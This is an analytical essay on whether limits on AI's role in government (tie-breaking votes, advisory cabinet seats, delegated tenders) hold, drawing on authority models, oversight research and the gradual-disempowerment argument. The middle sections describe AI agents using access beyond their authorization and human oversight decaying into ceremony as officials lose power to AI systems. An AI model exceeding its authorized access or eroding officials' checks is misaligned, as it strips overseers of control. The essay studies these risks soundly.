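# Limits on AI's role in government decisions and whether they hold

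## What a limited role for AI in government means

Governments have begun to give AI systems official positions, often with a stated limit on what the system may decide. For example, a hypothetical town council of four could add an AI system as a fifth member that votes only when the four people split evenly. Small bodies do face tied votes. In London, Ontario, a standing committee that used to have five members met with four while the mayor, who could otherwise have cast a vote, was travelling. One councillor warned that if a motion died on a tie, the full council would get no recommendation, CTV News reported in *Tie votes could tie-up decision making by city council*.

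An AI tiebreaker's only official role would be to end such deadlocks, so its vote would matter only when the four councillors split evenly. Its influence might still spread. The councillors may read its analysis before every vote, not just the ties, and after a quiet year they may decide to let it vote on everything. Someone also has to choose the supplier, write the system's instructions and pick the documents it works from, and that person's views about the town budget may affect those choices. The question is whether limiting an AI system's official role keeps its influence as small as the people who wrote the limit intended.

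### Roles in order of formal authority

Ranked by how much the rules let the system decide, official roles for AI run from office software to decisions that no person reviews.

1. A *tool used by staff* has no place in the proceedings, and people use its output in their own work. Boston's city government used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write titles for 16 years of council votes, and City of Boston's *City Council Roll Call Votes* page warns readers that there may be errors.
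2. An *advisory member* may speak or submit analysis but has no vote, like the 32 AI assistants that began advising the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates in September 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE launches 32 AI Cabinet advisers to support government decision-making* (2026).
3. A *tie-only vote* counts only when the other members split evenly, as in the four-member council.
4. A *full vote* counts on every question, like any other member's. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, gave one to an AI system called SKAI on its board in October 2025, according to BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026).
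5. A *delegated decision* is one that the system makes and puts into effect without a person approving each case. Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced something of this kind in 2025 when he said that a virtual minister named Diella would manage and award all public tenders, as Reporter.gr reported in *Ράμα*.

Tie-breaking votes differ in how much discretion they allow. The vice president of the United States can break Senate ties however he or she likes. The Speaker of the British House of Commons has little personal choice, since by convention he or she votes to keep debate open where possible and otherwise for the status quo. An AI seat limited to breaking ties could follow either pattern. People also disagree about which ties should count. Portland's charter says the mayor must vote on matters before the council in case of a tie, according to City of Portland's *Amend Council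 Organization and Procedure Code to include Council rule on tie-breaking*. Yet on 2 December 2026 the council voted 4–7 against making the mayor the tiebreaker on every deadlocked vote, according to Windowbox's *Portland City Council AM Session transcript, Dec 02, 2026* (2026).

Writers on AI use the terms for these roles inconsistently. *Competent but Rigid* (2023), a study of AI members in group decisions, cites a scheme in which "advisory" AI shares the right to decide, though an adviser in another text may have no such right. Whoever makes the decision is also not always the one who answers for it. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workers in three fields, found that clinicians in healthcare kept both the final decision and the blame, while in finance the system made the decision and staff had to explain it to the customer. A benefits clerk could easily end up in the same position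 as the finance staff.

### Formal and real authority

The ranking above is by *formal authority*, the right to make a decision under a rule or law. *Real authority* is effective control over the decision, whoever holds the formal right. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents an economic model of how one person can hold formal authority while another holds real authority, and the model does not depend on AI.

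In the model, a boss has the right to choose a project and a subordinate recommends one. Either may or may not learn what the projects are worth. An informed boss picks her own favourite, whatever the subordinate recommends. An uninformed boss approves an informed subordinate's proposal, because a blind choice could turn out worse. If *E* is the probability that the boss is informed and *e* the probability that the subordinate is, the subordinate controls the choice with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*, despite having no right to decide. To use invented numbers for the council, if its members have time to study three motions in ten and the AI system has good grounds for a view on nine in ten, the system would control 0.7 × 0.9, or 63 percent, of the outcomes, and most of those votes need not be ties.

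That figure overstates the harm, since the councillors would have wanted the same thing anyway on many of the motions. The model accounts for this with separate parameters for how much each side benefits from the other's preferred project. In the model, real authority can also pass to a subordinate without anyone being lazy. An uninformed boss does best by approving the proposal, and Aghion and Tirole find that overload and urgency both make her more likely to be in that position.

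The model fits AI imperfectly. It assumes that a subordinate who knows nothing prefers to admit it and recommend doing nothing. An AI system that writes a fluent recommendation whether or not it has grounds for one would break that assumption, and officials could then be approving guesses. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) nonetheless pointed out early that the distinction applies to machines, since a person may hold the right to switch a system off and still depend on that system for the information needed to use the right well.

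An *override* is an official's decision against the system's recommendation. The right to override is easy to write down, but *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for research teams, also requires that the person approving be able to inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks and actually refuse. A voter is *decisive* when changing that vote would change the outcome. A member can therefore vote on every question and never be decisive, though the same member's arguments may have influenced the others beforehand.

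The *stakes* of a decision are the size of its consequences and how hard they are to reverse. A wrong title on an old council vote takes a minute to fix, while selling a town's only clinic might be impossible to undo. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* suggests delegating routine, reversible actions broadly and requiring stronger authorization for those that are costly, risky or hard to reverse.

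A *limit holds* when the system's real authority stays within what the people who wrote the rule meant to allow. For a tie-only seat, this means the AI system settles deadlocks and leaves the other votes as they would have been, which is easy to state but not necessarily easy to measure. The limit is harder to state for an adviser, because advice is supposed to have an effect. It holds when a minister reads the advice, checks it and agrees, but not when a minister signs because forty more papers are waiting, though the minutes of the two meetings may look identical.

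### Scores, language models and agents

The purpose of a written limit on AI depends on the kind of system it covers. Rule-based systems apply conditions that people wrote in advance, such as an income ceiling for a benefit. Statistical systems use past cases to produce a score or a flag, such as the probability that a claim is fraudulent. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) gives reviewing tax returns, processing immigration applications and flagging welfare fraud as examples of government uses of AI. A system built for one of these tasks is already limited by its narrow function. No rule is needed to keep a fraud score out of a debate about the road budget, because the score is irrelevant there.

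Language models lack that built-in confinement because they generate text in response to almost any request. The same model can comment on the road budget, the clinic and the wording of the fraud policy. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, points out that a prediction is one input to a decision, whereas a language model typically proposes an action and gives reasons for it. Park also describes such models sorting incoming cases, generating options and condensing long files into summaries. An official who reads a model's summary and picks among three options it drafted still formally makes the decision, but has handed much of the choice to the model. A staff tool can therefore have more real authority than a member with a vote.

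Agents are AI systems, now usually built on language models, that can carry out steps in other software as well as write about them. In *Emirati experts* (2026), a report by the UAE's state news agency, WAM, the agentic-AI specialist Mohammed Alketbi describes systems that break an objective into tasks, monitor developments and identify when further action may be needed. He adds that this would not replace ministerial judgement. But letting an agent act directly removes a chance to review the action beforehand, and it can make the consequences faster and harder to reverse, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes. The limit on an agent therefore has to cover accounts, payments and publishing rights as well as votes.

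More capable AI does not always get a higher official role. According to *The Perennial Quest for Board Independence* (Kamalnath, 2020), a Hong Kong venture capital firm let VITAL, a machine-learning algorithm for life sciences investment, vote at board meetings in 2014. The UAE's AI advisers can handle a far wider range of tasks but have no vote.

### How a limit can fail

The most visible failure is an open change of the rule, as when the four councillors amend their procedures to give the AI system a full vote. This may be a sensible decision and anyone can contest it, but it removes the original limit. Limits that rest on a promise are even easier to drop. Ken Castner, mayor of Homer, Alaska, campaigned on a pledge not to break ties, because he did not want council members to depend on him. He then broke a couple, and in August 2019 told the council to assume that he would vote for anything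 he introduced, according to KBBI's *Homer City Council recap* (2019). Governments can also announce a wider scope for AI well ahead of time. In April 2026 the UAE announced a plan to move half of government sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years, which WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council* (2026) links to "more autonomous execution and decision-making".

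Officials can also stop exercising the role a rule gives them, even though the rule itself hasn't changed. One cause is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* warns that approval then risks becoming ceremonial, leaving a person to answer for outcomes he or she could not meaningfully control. It adds that explanations and confidence scores have not reliably improved how well people and machines perform together. A related habit is *selective adherence*, which means following a machine's advice when it matches what one already believed. Its effect on real authority is less clear, because the official may have already decided and be using the machine to justify the decision. In that case, the system adds weight to a human prejudice without controlling much itself. Neither habit breaks a rule, so an auditor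 may find little.

Sometimes the system or its users break the rule. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that a system's technical access may exceed its authorization. For example, an agent with permission only to draft the council's agenda may have a login that can publish it. A clerk in a hurry may also let an advisory tool send out the decision letters. According to the paper, written restrictions work only where procedures and technical controls enforce them.

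The remaining danger is that whoever builds or runs the system will use it to steer decisions. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) argues that an agent with no ambition of its own is still not neutral, because it becomes a perfect instrument for the people who set its objective, permitted actions and data. A council that lets its AI member vote only to break ties could still be giving the supplier a say in every tie. Albania shows why the operator matters, since prosecutors there are investigating alleged bid-rigging at the agency that built and runs Diella. However, El País (Uruguay)'s *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* reports no sign that anyone used Diella's own platform for it.

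Steering can also be unintentional. Park uses the term "stacked delegation" for cases where an organisation delegates judgement to a system whose boundaries the vendor has already fixed. To test how tight those boundaries are, Park ran 20 either-or scenarios on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and on Meta's Llama before and after alignment training. This training fine-tunes a model to fit values its vendor has chosen. Afterwards, Llama was substantially less able to change its recommendation when the context gave legitimate reasons to, and the commercial models were roughly as rigid or more so. The scenarios concerned management decisions, so they do not show what a model would do in a cabinet, but they suggest that a government that buys a model may be unable to override some of its defaults with instructions.

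A role can also carry less influence than its title suggests. When *Competent but Rigid* gave an AI system an equal vote in a small group, the system still played a secondary part. Diella's role in tenders remained unclear almost a year after its appointment, and Rama has said that his government is not delegating final decisions to it (El País, *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate*, 2026). These weak roles are poor evidence about limits, because a limit on a system that hardly anyone consults has barely been tested.

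### Four positions

Supporters of a limited role hold that an AI system can give officials faster and broader analysis while people keep the decisions. Sceptics of limits expect officials to rely on the system so much that it gains real authority, whatever the rules say. Opponents of any official role hold that people alone should make public decisions. They can cite *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), which objects to replacing votes with AI because voting makes people's equality concrete and transparent. Advocates of a larger role would let AI systems decide more, and *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) calls the shift towards governance by automated authorities "not only inevitable but also potentially desirable".

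## The case for giving AI a limited seat

Supporters of a limited seat want a system that reads every paper, keeps track of past decisions and has no personal interest in who wins a contract, while ministers or councillors still make the decisions. The United Arab Emirates, Kazakhstan's wealth fund and Albania have each used part of this argument to explain why they gave AI a role, and some scholars defend a similar division of labour.

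### What the public body gains

The UAE's stated reason for giving AI a seat is better analysis. Its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that an AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle with focus on foreign trade*, he said the system would analyse decisions in real time and give technical advice. It would also advise the boards of all federal entities and government companies.

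Ministers tend to understand their own field best. Yaser Alshehhi, an Emirati specialist in AI strategy, told WAM that a transport policy can affect the economy, infrastructure and society, and that AI can help officials spot those links before they decide. In the four-member council, a system might flag that the clinic's evening patients arrive on a bus the council is considering cutting, which any councillor could have worked out but possibly none would have checked.

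In *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, Sætra (2020) notes that AI has done better than people at some problems that need strategic reasoning over a lot of data, and argues that few human activities fit that description better than politics. His defence predates today's language models and assumes that AI will become good at forming policy.

Some evidence for the claim comes from narrower tasks. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) cites research suggesting that algorithms may improve on biased or inattentive judges in bail decisions, and that AI systems can make better diagnoses than many doctors. In both tasks, someone can often check the answer later, for example by seeing whether a released defendant appears in court. But a cabinet that expands a port may never learn whether the money would have done more good elsewhere.

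Kazakhstan's fund, Samruk-Kazyna, emphasised the memory of SKAI, the AI system with a vote on its board. SKAI draws on the board's decisions since 2008 and on internal and external rules, according to the fund's *First in the Region* (2025). A director who joined last year may not know why the board refused a similar loan a decade ago, and the people who do know may have left. The fund runs SKAI in a closed system on a supercomputer inside Kazakhstan so that board papers do not leave the country. Old decisions can be a poor guide, however. If a board has always been too generous to one subsidiary, an AI system that learns from its decisions could repeat the mistake.

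Albania's case for using AI in government is that it would reduce bribery. One in four users of public services there admitted to paying a bribe in the previous 12 months, according to the European Union Institute for Security Studies (EUISS, 2025). The prime minister, Edi Rama, calls Albania a "country of cousins" and says that technology has no friends, accepts no coffees and fears no reprisals, El País reported. In *The Perfect Politician*, the philosopher Lechterman also lists among the advantages of automated politicians that they are hard to bribe and never get tired.

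Rama's point about reprisals is easy to underrate. The corruption case around the agency that runs Diella, his virtual minister, includes an allegation that people kidnapped and intimidated a technology businessman to make him withdraw from a tender. A computer program can't be intimidated this way, but an official who fears such treatment may give way without taking any money.

But they can threaten or pay the people who run it. Prosecutors put the agency's director and her deputy under house arrest in that same case. The gain is therefore real only if corrupting the operators is harder, or easier to detect, than corrupting an official. It could be easier to detect because, as *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out, AI decision-makers can in principle be transparent and open to audit. A change to a system's instructions can leave a record, which an official's private motive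 does not, but someone independent has to keep that record and read it.

Openness is a better reason to give AI an official seat than analysis or memory, both of which a body could get from an unannounced tool. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, write that AI already pervades many parts of democratic government, largely without people's notice or consent. A minister's staff can use an AI tool to draft options without having to announce it. With an official seat, the public at least knows where the system is and has a rule they can cite in a complaint when someone breaks it.

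### Why people keep the decision

A system that useful could arguably do more than advise, and many people seem willing to let it. Lechterman reports a 2021 survey by IE University in which 51 percent of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Support was above 75 percent in China, 40 percent in the United States and 31 percent in Britain. The question was about replacement, so the results do not show how many of these people would be content with an adviser.

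One reason to limit AI to advice is that most of a politician's job is work other than analysis, such as bargaining with colleagues, managing staff and meeting the people their decisions affect. Lechterman thinks a chatbot could not do this work without human supervision. A limited seat would use the system only for analysis, which it does well. Lechterman allows that a more advanced agent might one day do the rest of the job better than most people, which would weaken this reason.

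A more durable reason concerns goals. Sætra's defence applies to a system in which people control society's direction and fundamental goals. On the council, the members would decide whether the town prefers a clinic or lower taxes, and the AI system would work out what each would cost. These tasks overlap, because whoever estimates the cost of the clinic has to choose how many years to include and whether to count patients' shorter drive as a benefit, and those choices can decide the vote. EUISS raises a similar worry about how Diella would sort and frame information for officials.

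People also need someone to hold responsible. When Rama presented Diella, the opposition asked whom the police would arrest if the AI minister made a mistake, and whether it would be the programmer. The government never named anyone as legally responsible for Diella's decisions, according to El País (Uruguay). *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* treats this as an unsolved problem for AI arbiters in general, because a judge's legitimacy depends on a framework of accountability that independent AI agents don't yet have. The problem is smaller when AI only advises, because a human minister always signs the decision.

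Public bodies owe people more than correct answers. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) calls accuracy "necessary but insufficient" for government agencies, and also lists legality, reasoned decisions, transparency, participation and review. A system that correctly predicts which bus route will lose money provides only accuracy, whereas a council that listens to passengers, votes and explains its decision can provide the rest.

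### Why a vote only in ties appeals

An adviser cannot end a deadlock, and deadlocks can be harmful. In Flint, Michigan, a council member died in September 2024, which left the council divided between two factions. They could not agree on a temporary replacement and missed the legal deadline for a budget, and hundreds of city employees nearly lost their jobs, according to Michigan Public (2025). An AI tiebreaker could have given Flint a budget on time, but it might not have been a good budget.

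The tie-only AI vote is a hypothetical design with no known author or trial, so the case for it has to rest on its rules and on what human tiebreakers do. Its main attraction is that the AI can never defeat a human majority. It votes only when the councillors are evenly split, so whichever side it picks already has the support of half of them.

That protection depends on how the rule is worded. In Aurora, Colorado, the mayor normally votes only to break a tie or to create one, according to Sentinel Colorado. Creating a tie can stop a motion that is ahead by one vote, so a town that copied Aurora's rule for its AI seat would let the system block a human majority.

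The seat also looks like a low-risk way to test trust, because the system would decide few questions and many of them would be minor. When Austin was considering an extra council district, council member Greg Casar said that ties were most likely on amendments and procedural steps, which often come down to one vote (Austin Monitor, *Prop G's extra Council seat could mean gridlock*, 2021). Many of an AI tiebreaker's votes might therefore concern wording and timetables. But some amendments matter a great deal, and one that delays the clinic's funding by five years may do as much damage as a vote to close the clinic.

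### How much a better tiebreaker helps

To see what the council might gain, suppose that every question has a right answer and that each of the four members finds it with probability 0.6, independently of the others. A tie occurs when exactly two members are right, which can happen in six ways, so its probability is 6 × 0.6² × 0.4² = 0.3456. The probability that at least three members are right is 4 × 0.6³ × 0.4 + 0.6⁴ = 0.4752. If the tiebreaker is right with probability *q*, independently of the members, the whole body is right with probability 0.4752 + 0.3456*q*.

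| Who breaks the tie | Right on ties | Body right overall |
|---|---|---|
| A coin | 50% | 64.8% |
| A fifth person as able as the others | 60% | 68.3% |
| An AI system | 80% | 75.2% |

With the AI system instead of the coin, the town gets about one more decision in ten right. That is a large gain for a vote that counts only about a third of the time. But an AI system that is right 80 percent of the time would do better still if it decided everything alone, so the limit lowers the town's accuracy by almost five percentage points. Supporters of the limit therefore need a reason other than accuracy, such as having a person to answer for the decision.

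A coin flip is also an unusual baseline, because many bodies let a tied motion fail. When a Portland committee considered a tie-breaking rule in 2025, it replaced a draft that called tied votes "inconclusive" with one under which the vote fails, according to the City of Portland. How well that rule works depends on the motions. In the example, the two members on each side are equally able, so a tie is no evidence about whether the motion is good. If seven motions in ten are bad, letting ties fail gives the right result in 70 percent of ties, and the body is right 71.7 percent of the time overall without any AI. The AI system then adds only 3.5 percentage points. If seven in ten are good, the rule lowers the body's accuracy to 57.9 percent, and the AI system looks far more useful. A council should probably find out which kind of motions it ties on before it buys an AI system.

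The 80 percent figure is the weakest part of the example, because ties tend to occur on hard questions. Suppose half of the questions are easy, with each member right 90 percent of the time, and the other half are hard, with each member right only 50 percent of the time. About 89 percent of the ties would then fall on the hard questions. An AI system that gets 95 percent of the easy questions and 65 percent of the hard ones right still averages 80 percent, but it would be right on only about 68 percent of the ties. In the original example, the system's gain over a coin toss disappears if its accuracy on ties falls to 50 percent, and below that the coin is better. Overall accuracy is therefore the wrong figure to ask a supplier for.

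A partial remedy is to let the system abstain. The essay-ranking system in *Competent but Rigid*, which voted alongside two teachers, compared results from five versions of its model and flagged uncertainty to the teachers when the likely scores of two essays overlapped. An AI tiebreaker could abstain when its result is uncertain and leave those ties to the council's ordinary rule. It would settle fewer deadlocks, and the remedy works only if the system tends to flag the questions it would get wrong.

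The calculation also assumes that everyone judges independently, which is unlikely if all four councillors read the system's analysis before they vote. A mistake in that analysis could then lead all four to vote the wrong way, leaving no tie to break.

Finally, many public questions have no agreed right answer. If two councillors want the clinic and two want lower taxes, it is unclear what an 80 percent accurate tiebreaker would be accurate about. The tie may mean that two neighbourhoods need different things. *Beyond Majority*, a summary of studies from the MIT Media Lab, recommends that AI tools for reaching consensus examine the structure of a disagreement, including people's stated concerns and how subgroups respond, rather than rely only on vote counts. For instance, a system might find that one opponent would accept a smaller clinic with Saturday hours. Finding this could help the town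 more than a casting vote, and an AI adviser could do it without a vote. The tie-only seat makes most sense for questions that depend mainly on facts, such as which of two bids meets the specification.

### Extending the role as a record builds up

Nobody can know in advance how well an AI system will do in a particular council, which is the argument for extending its role gradually. The council begins with decisions where a mistake would do little harm, compares the system's choices with what happened, and then widens or narrows its role. The system might start by breaking ties on procedural questions, move on to ties on ordinary spending, and eventually get a full vote. Towns treat new finance officers in much the same way, letting them approve small invoices before large contracts. The approach should appeal to cautious people as well as enthusiasts, since a bad record is a reason to take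 the role away.

A tie-only seat produces evidence slowly. If a council had ten ties a year, it might require an AI system to decide at least eight correctly. Coin flips would meet that mark about 5 percent of the time, while a system that is 80 percent accurate would miss it about a third of the time. With thirty ties and a pass mark of twenty, coin flips would still pass about 5 percent of the time, but the 80 percent accurate system would pass about 97 percent of the time. Collecting thirty ties would take three years, and someone would still have to judge which decisions were right.

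The council could gather evidence faster by having the system record an uncounted vote on every motion. But most motions would be easy, and agreement on easy questions shows little. According to BAQ.KZ, SKAI had taken part in six board meetings by January 2026, each with three to seven questions, and had voted in favour of almost everything, as had the other directors. Those 18 to 42 votes are almost no evidence of what SKAI would do if the directors were split.

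Even a long record on small matters may not carry over to large ones. Closing a town's only clinic has few precedents, so the decision may be unlike any the system has handled well before. One large mistake can also outweigh many small savings. If the AI system saved the town $2,000 on each of 200 small votes, a single $4 million mistake would lose ten times what it had saved.

The incentive to interfere also grows with the size of the decision. Few people would bribe a supplier over the date of a meeting, but a developer who wants the clinic's land might. Years of clean votes on timetables could show that a system is competent without testing its resistance to bribery, which was one of the reasons for giving it a seat. The record also applies only to the version of the system that cast those votes, so if the supplier replaces the model, the council may have to start a new record.

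Supporters can reply that human careers have the same weakness. Voters promote mayors to higher office based on much smaller decisions, because they rarely have better evidence. This is a fair point, but an official who is promoted too far can still lose the job, the pension or, in a corruption case, their freedom. Rama praised technology for fearing no reprisals, but that also means the threat of punishment cannot deter it.

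An AI's role may grow before anyone has assembled a record of its performance. The UAE's AI system was due to start advising the cabinet in January 2026. That September, the cabinet launched its new AI advisers and also approved a system for issuing decisions with support from agentic AI "within a governed framework", Khaleej Times reported. The reasons given were continuity of work and speed, neither of which depends on the quality of the earlier advice. A council that wants its AI seat to grow only on merit would have to write down, before the first tie, how many correct votes would expand the AI's role and how many wrong ones would reverse that expansion.

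## The case that limits on AI's role will give way

Sceptics of limits expect a council's AI system to gain a wider role as it comes to hold more information about the council's business than the councillors do. They expect this even if the council has written down how many correct votes the system needs first.

### Better advice, less checking

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the adviser's share of decisions is (1 − *E*) × *e*, the chance that the official is uninformed and the adviser is informed. If a minister informs herself about 60 percent of the matters that reach her, and her AI adviser is informed about 70 percent, the adviser decides 0.4 × 0.7, or 28 percent, of them.

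Now the ministry buys a better system, which raises *e* to 0.95. If the minister went on checking as before, the system's share would rise to 38 percent. But she finds the advice reliable and stops reading the background papers, so *E* falls to 0.2. The system now decides 0.8 × 0.95, or 76 percent, of cases. Most of the increase came from the minister checking less, and the rules have not changed.

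In the model, *E* drops because an official gains less from checking. She keeps checking until the burden of a little more outweighs its benefit to her, which is (1 − α*e*)*B*. Here *B* is the value to her of her own favourite project, and α is the share of that value she can expect from the adviser's favourite. The benefit shrinks when the adviser knows more or its aims are closer to hers, so control passes fastest to an adviser that officials have good reason to trust. If the burden of checking rises with the square of the effort, *E* falls from 0.6 to 0.2 when α is about 0.93. With an α of only 0.5, the same improvement in the adviser lowers *E* to about 0.48, and the adviser ends up with 49 percent of cases.

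All this assumes that the adviser's aims are close enough to the official's that its favourite project is better for her than doing nothing. If some proposals would do real harm, an uninformed official should not approve whatever the adviser proposes. She could instead demand evidence that rules out the harmful ones, as Aghion and Tirole note, provided she can verify it. A minister can verify a quotation from a contract, but not a forecast of what a port will earn in 2045.

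The minister may have no reason to mind if she is right about α. Suppose her best project is worth 1, and a case is worth 0 when neither she nor the adviser is informed. With α at 0.93, she averaged 0.86 under the old system and averages 0.91 under the new one, with less work. But if α is really 0.5, perhaps because the supplier's instructions favour projects she would not have chosen, she averages 0.58, when checking 60 percent of cases would have given her 0.79. An official who rarely checks may not be able to tell which value of α is correct.

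In the original model, a boss who loses some control also gets more initiative in return, because a human subordinate looks harder for good projects when the boss overrules him less. AI may not provide this benefit, since an AI system puts the same effort into its next report however often officials reject the last one.

In the model, replacing one minister with four councillors can lower the chance that anyone checks an AI system for mistakes. Any of the councillors could catch a mistake, but because they all share the benefit of checking, each has a reason to leave it to the others. Members who distrust each other have more reason to inform themselves, so a quarrelsome council could watch its AI system more closely than a friendly one, though an adviser may also be able to play the members off against one another.

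### Requiring a person to check

Governments often respond to such worries by requiring a person to oversee the system. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents that take this approach. Twenty-three were passed or proposed laws, and eight were official guidance. The other ten concerned American risk scores for criminal defendants or for families reported to child welfare services in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Twenty of the documents restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, as the EU's data protection law does. Fourteen insist that officials keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

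Green first argues that people cannot reliably do the checking that these policies assign to them. They defer to wrong advice, and when they override a system they often make the decision worse. Explanations can increase their trust in wrong recommendations. Advice can also affect people without their noticing. In experiments with simulated court decisions, risk scores led judges, law students and laypeople to give more weight to risk relative to other considerations. Similarly, a councillor may spend a whole meeting on costs because the AI system's report began with them, then reject its recommendation to close the clinic. A count of overrides would credit that decision to human judgement and miss the report's influence.

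Second, he claims that oversight rules make poor systems look safe enough to buy, and shift the blame from the people who chose them to the staff who use them. Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigators. Yet the chief's department had chosen to use the system, which he himself said was wrong 96 percent of the time.

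Green also finds a contradiction in a ruling by Wisconsin's Supreme Court, *State v. Loomis* (2016). The court let judges consider a risk score at sentencing as long as the score did not determine the sentence, and it upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. But advice can improve decisions only if it changes some of them. A rule that an AI adviser to a cabinet may inform decisions but not determine them has the same problem, because it leaves unclear how often a minister may change her mind because of the system's advice.

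His alternative, institutional oversight, requires an agency to justify a system before adopting it. In the first stage, the agency explains in writing why it should use an algorithm for that decision at all. Some uses would be off limits however accurate the system was, and the more a decision needs individual judgement, the weaker the case for automation. The agency must also show, through experiments with the people who will use the system, that they can oversee it and that decisions improve. In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the agency's report and can refuse permission. Green models this on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval to use surveillance technology.

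The evidence for Green's first claim comes largely from people handling individual cases, such as judges and police officers, and from tools that produce scores or matches. A cabinet makes fewer decisions, has staff to check them and faces an opposition that wants to find mistakes. But a language model's advice on a port or a tax is harder to test than a prediction about one defendant. Green's remedy also requires a reviewer who is separate from the user, so parliament would have to review any AI adviser the cabinet used.

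### Why the shift is hard to undo

Sceptics think a period of relying on an AI system can do lasting damage, because several things make it hard for officials to go back to checking its decisions. The first is loss of skill. Green cites Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "ironies of automation". An agency buys a system because it outperforms the staff, then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes, which is harder than doing the original task, even as they get less practice.

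The decline can begin before the AI system works well. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that people and firms invest less in a skill once they expect machines to take it over. A town might not replace its retiring budget analyst because it expects an AI system to do the costings soon. In the model, losing her raises the cost of checking. If that cost doubles and the council then goes back to its old, weaker AI system, *E* recovers to only 0.3 instead of 0.6. The old system would then decide 49 percent of cases, up from 28 percent the first time.

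Officials may also have to justify disagreement but not agreement. Allegheny County's child welfare department requires written reasons and a supervisor's approval for overrides, according to Green. This is a sensible protection against careless overrides, but it makes disagreeing more work than agreeing. An official who thinks a recommendation is slightly wrong may let it pass, and slight disagreements are probably the most common kind. Fear of blame can also discourage overrides, since an official who overrides the system and turns out to be wrong has nobody to share the blame with. The Detroit case shows that people can also get into trouble for following a machine, but that mistake had an obvious victim, whereas people may never find out that a council spent too much on a road because an AI system recommended it.

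A council that depends on a supplier's AI system will find it harder to stop using it. After five years, the council's records, report templates and staff routines may all fit one product, and the person who remembers the old way of preparing a budget may have retired. The supplier can then raise its price or replace the underlying model, and the council may have to accept. Councillors could still reject a recommendation, but that would not let them choose how the system weighs a clinic against a tax cut. This step in the argument is an inference from how organisations come to depend on software, so it carries less weight than the experiments on oversight. A council could reduce this dependence by keeping its records in an open format and occasionally preparing a budget without the system.

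### From one office to a whole state

Competition is the last step, and it matters most in the larger argument by Kulveit and colleagues, who describe how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. Citizens now influence a government by voting and because it needs them to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army and police. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can become less responsive to them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same could happen to other governments if AI systems did most of the work and generated most of the revenue.

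Politicians might still be elected and sign laws, but they would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Any human review of those answers might also depend on AI. A government that kept people doing this work could fall behind a rival that did not, especially in defence and economic planning.

The strength of that pressure depends on the institution. An air force that needs ten minutes to approve what an enemy's system approves in one second could lose a battle. A town that takes an extra week over its budget loses very little, so competition gives the four councillors almost no reason to give up their role. The part of the argument about taxes and armies also requires AI that can replace most human labour, whereas a minister can start relying on AI advice today.

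*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical essay, accepts that most people could gradually lose power but doubts that everyone would. The people running the leading states and AI companies would be few enough to coordinate, and they could ask honest AI advisers whether they were about to lose control. The essay expects power to collect in the hands of those few people unless the AI systems were misaligned, meaning that they pursued aims people did not want. Its guess is that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. A limit on the AI system's role could then hold on paper and in practice while the public lost influence to whoever controlled the system.

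The British monarchy is evidence for both sides. The government still does a great deal in the king's name although he has almost no say in it, so formal authority can long outlast the power behind it. But kings lost much of that power in open conflict. Parliament's side executed Charles I in 1649, and his son James II lost the throne in 1688. If AI systems took power from ministers in that way, people would at least see it happening.

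### Reasons officials might keep control

Governments have always relied on people who know more than ministers do, such as generals, tax lawyers and central bankers. Rival advisers, elections and courts have kept these experts in check, though imperfectly. In the earlier example, if a second adviser informs the minister about half of the matters she hasn't studied, *E* rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and the AI system's share falls from 76 percent to 38 percent. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests going further and giving everyone an AI system that represents their political interests. Adding advisers works only if they are independent, because two assistants built on the same model may miss the same things.

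Kulveit and colleagues reply that the judges, journalists and opposition parties who check ministers are under the same pressure to replace human work with AI. *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, an essay defending the argument, compares turning from one institution to the next to a shell game, because all of them are coming to rely less on people at once. The reply is strongest for courts and newspapers that use the same few AI systems as the government, and weaker for a local opponent who knows that the clinic's car park is full every evening, whatever the AI system estimates.

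Another answer is that deference may be good judgement. The minister whose results improved from 0.86 to 0.91 was right to check less, just as most patients are right not to repeat their own blood tests. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. This may be true, but it concedes that the limit gives way and defends the result. If a government promised its citizens that AI would only advise, and then followed its advice on everything because it was usually right, the government would still have broken its promise.

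Some officials don't defer to algorithms. Green reports that American judges frequently overrule algorithms that recommend releasing a defendant before trial, and he thinks this usually makes matters worse. His evidence weakens part of the sceptics' case, because these judges have kept real authority over the decision, even though they are poor overseers by his standards.

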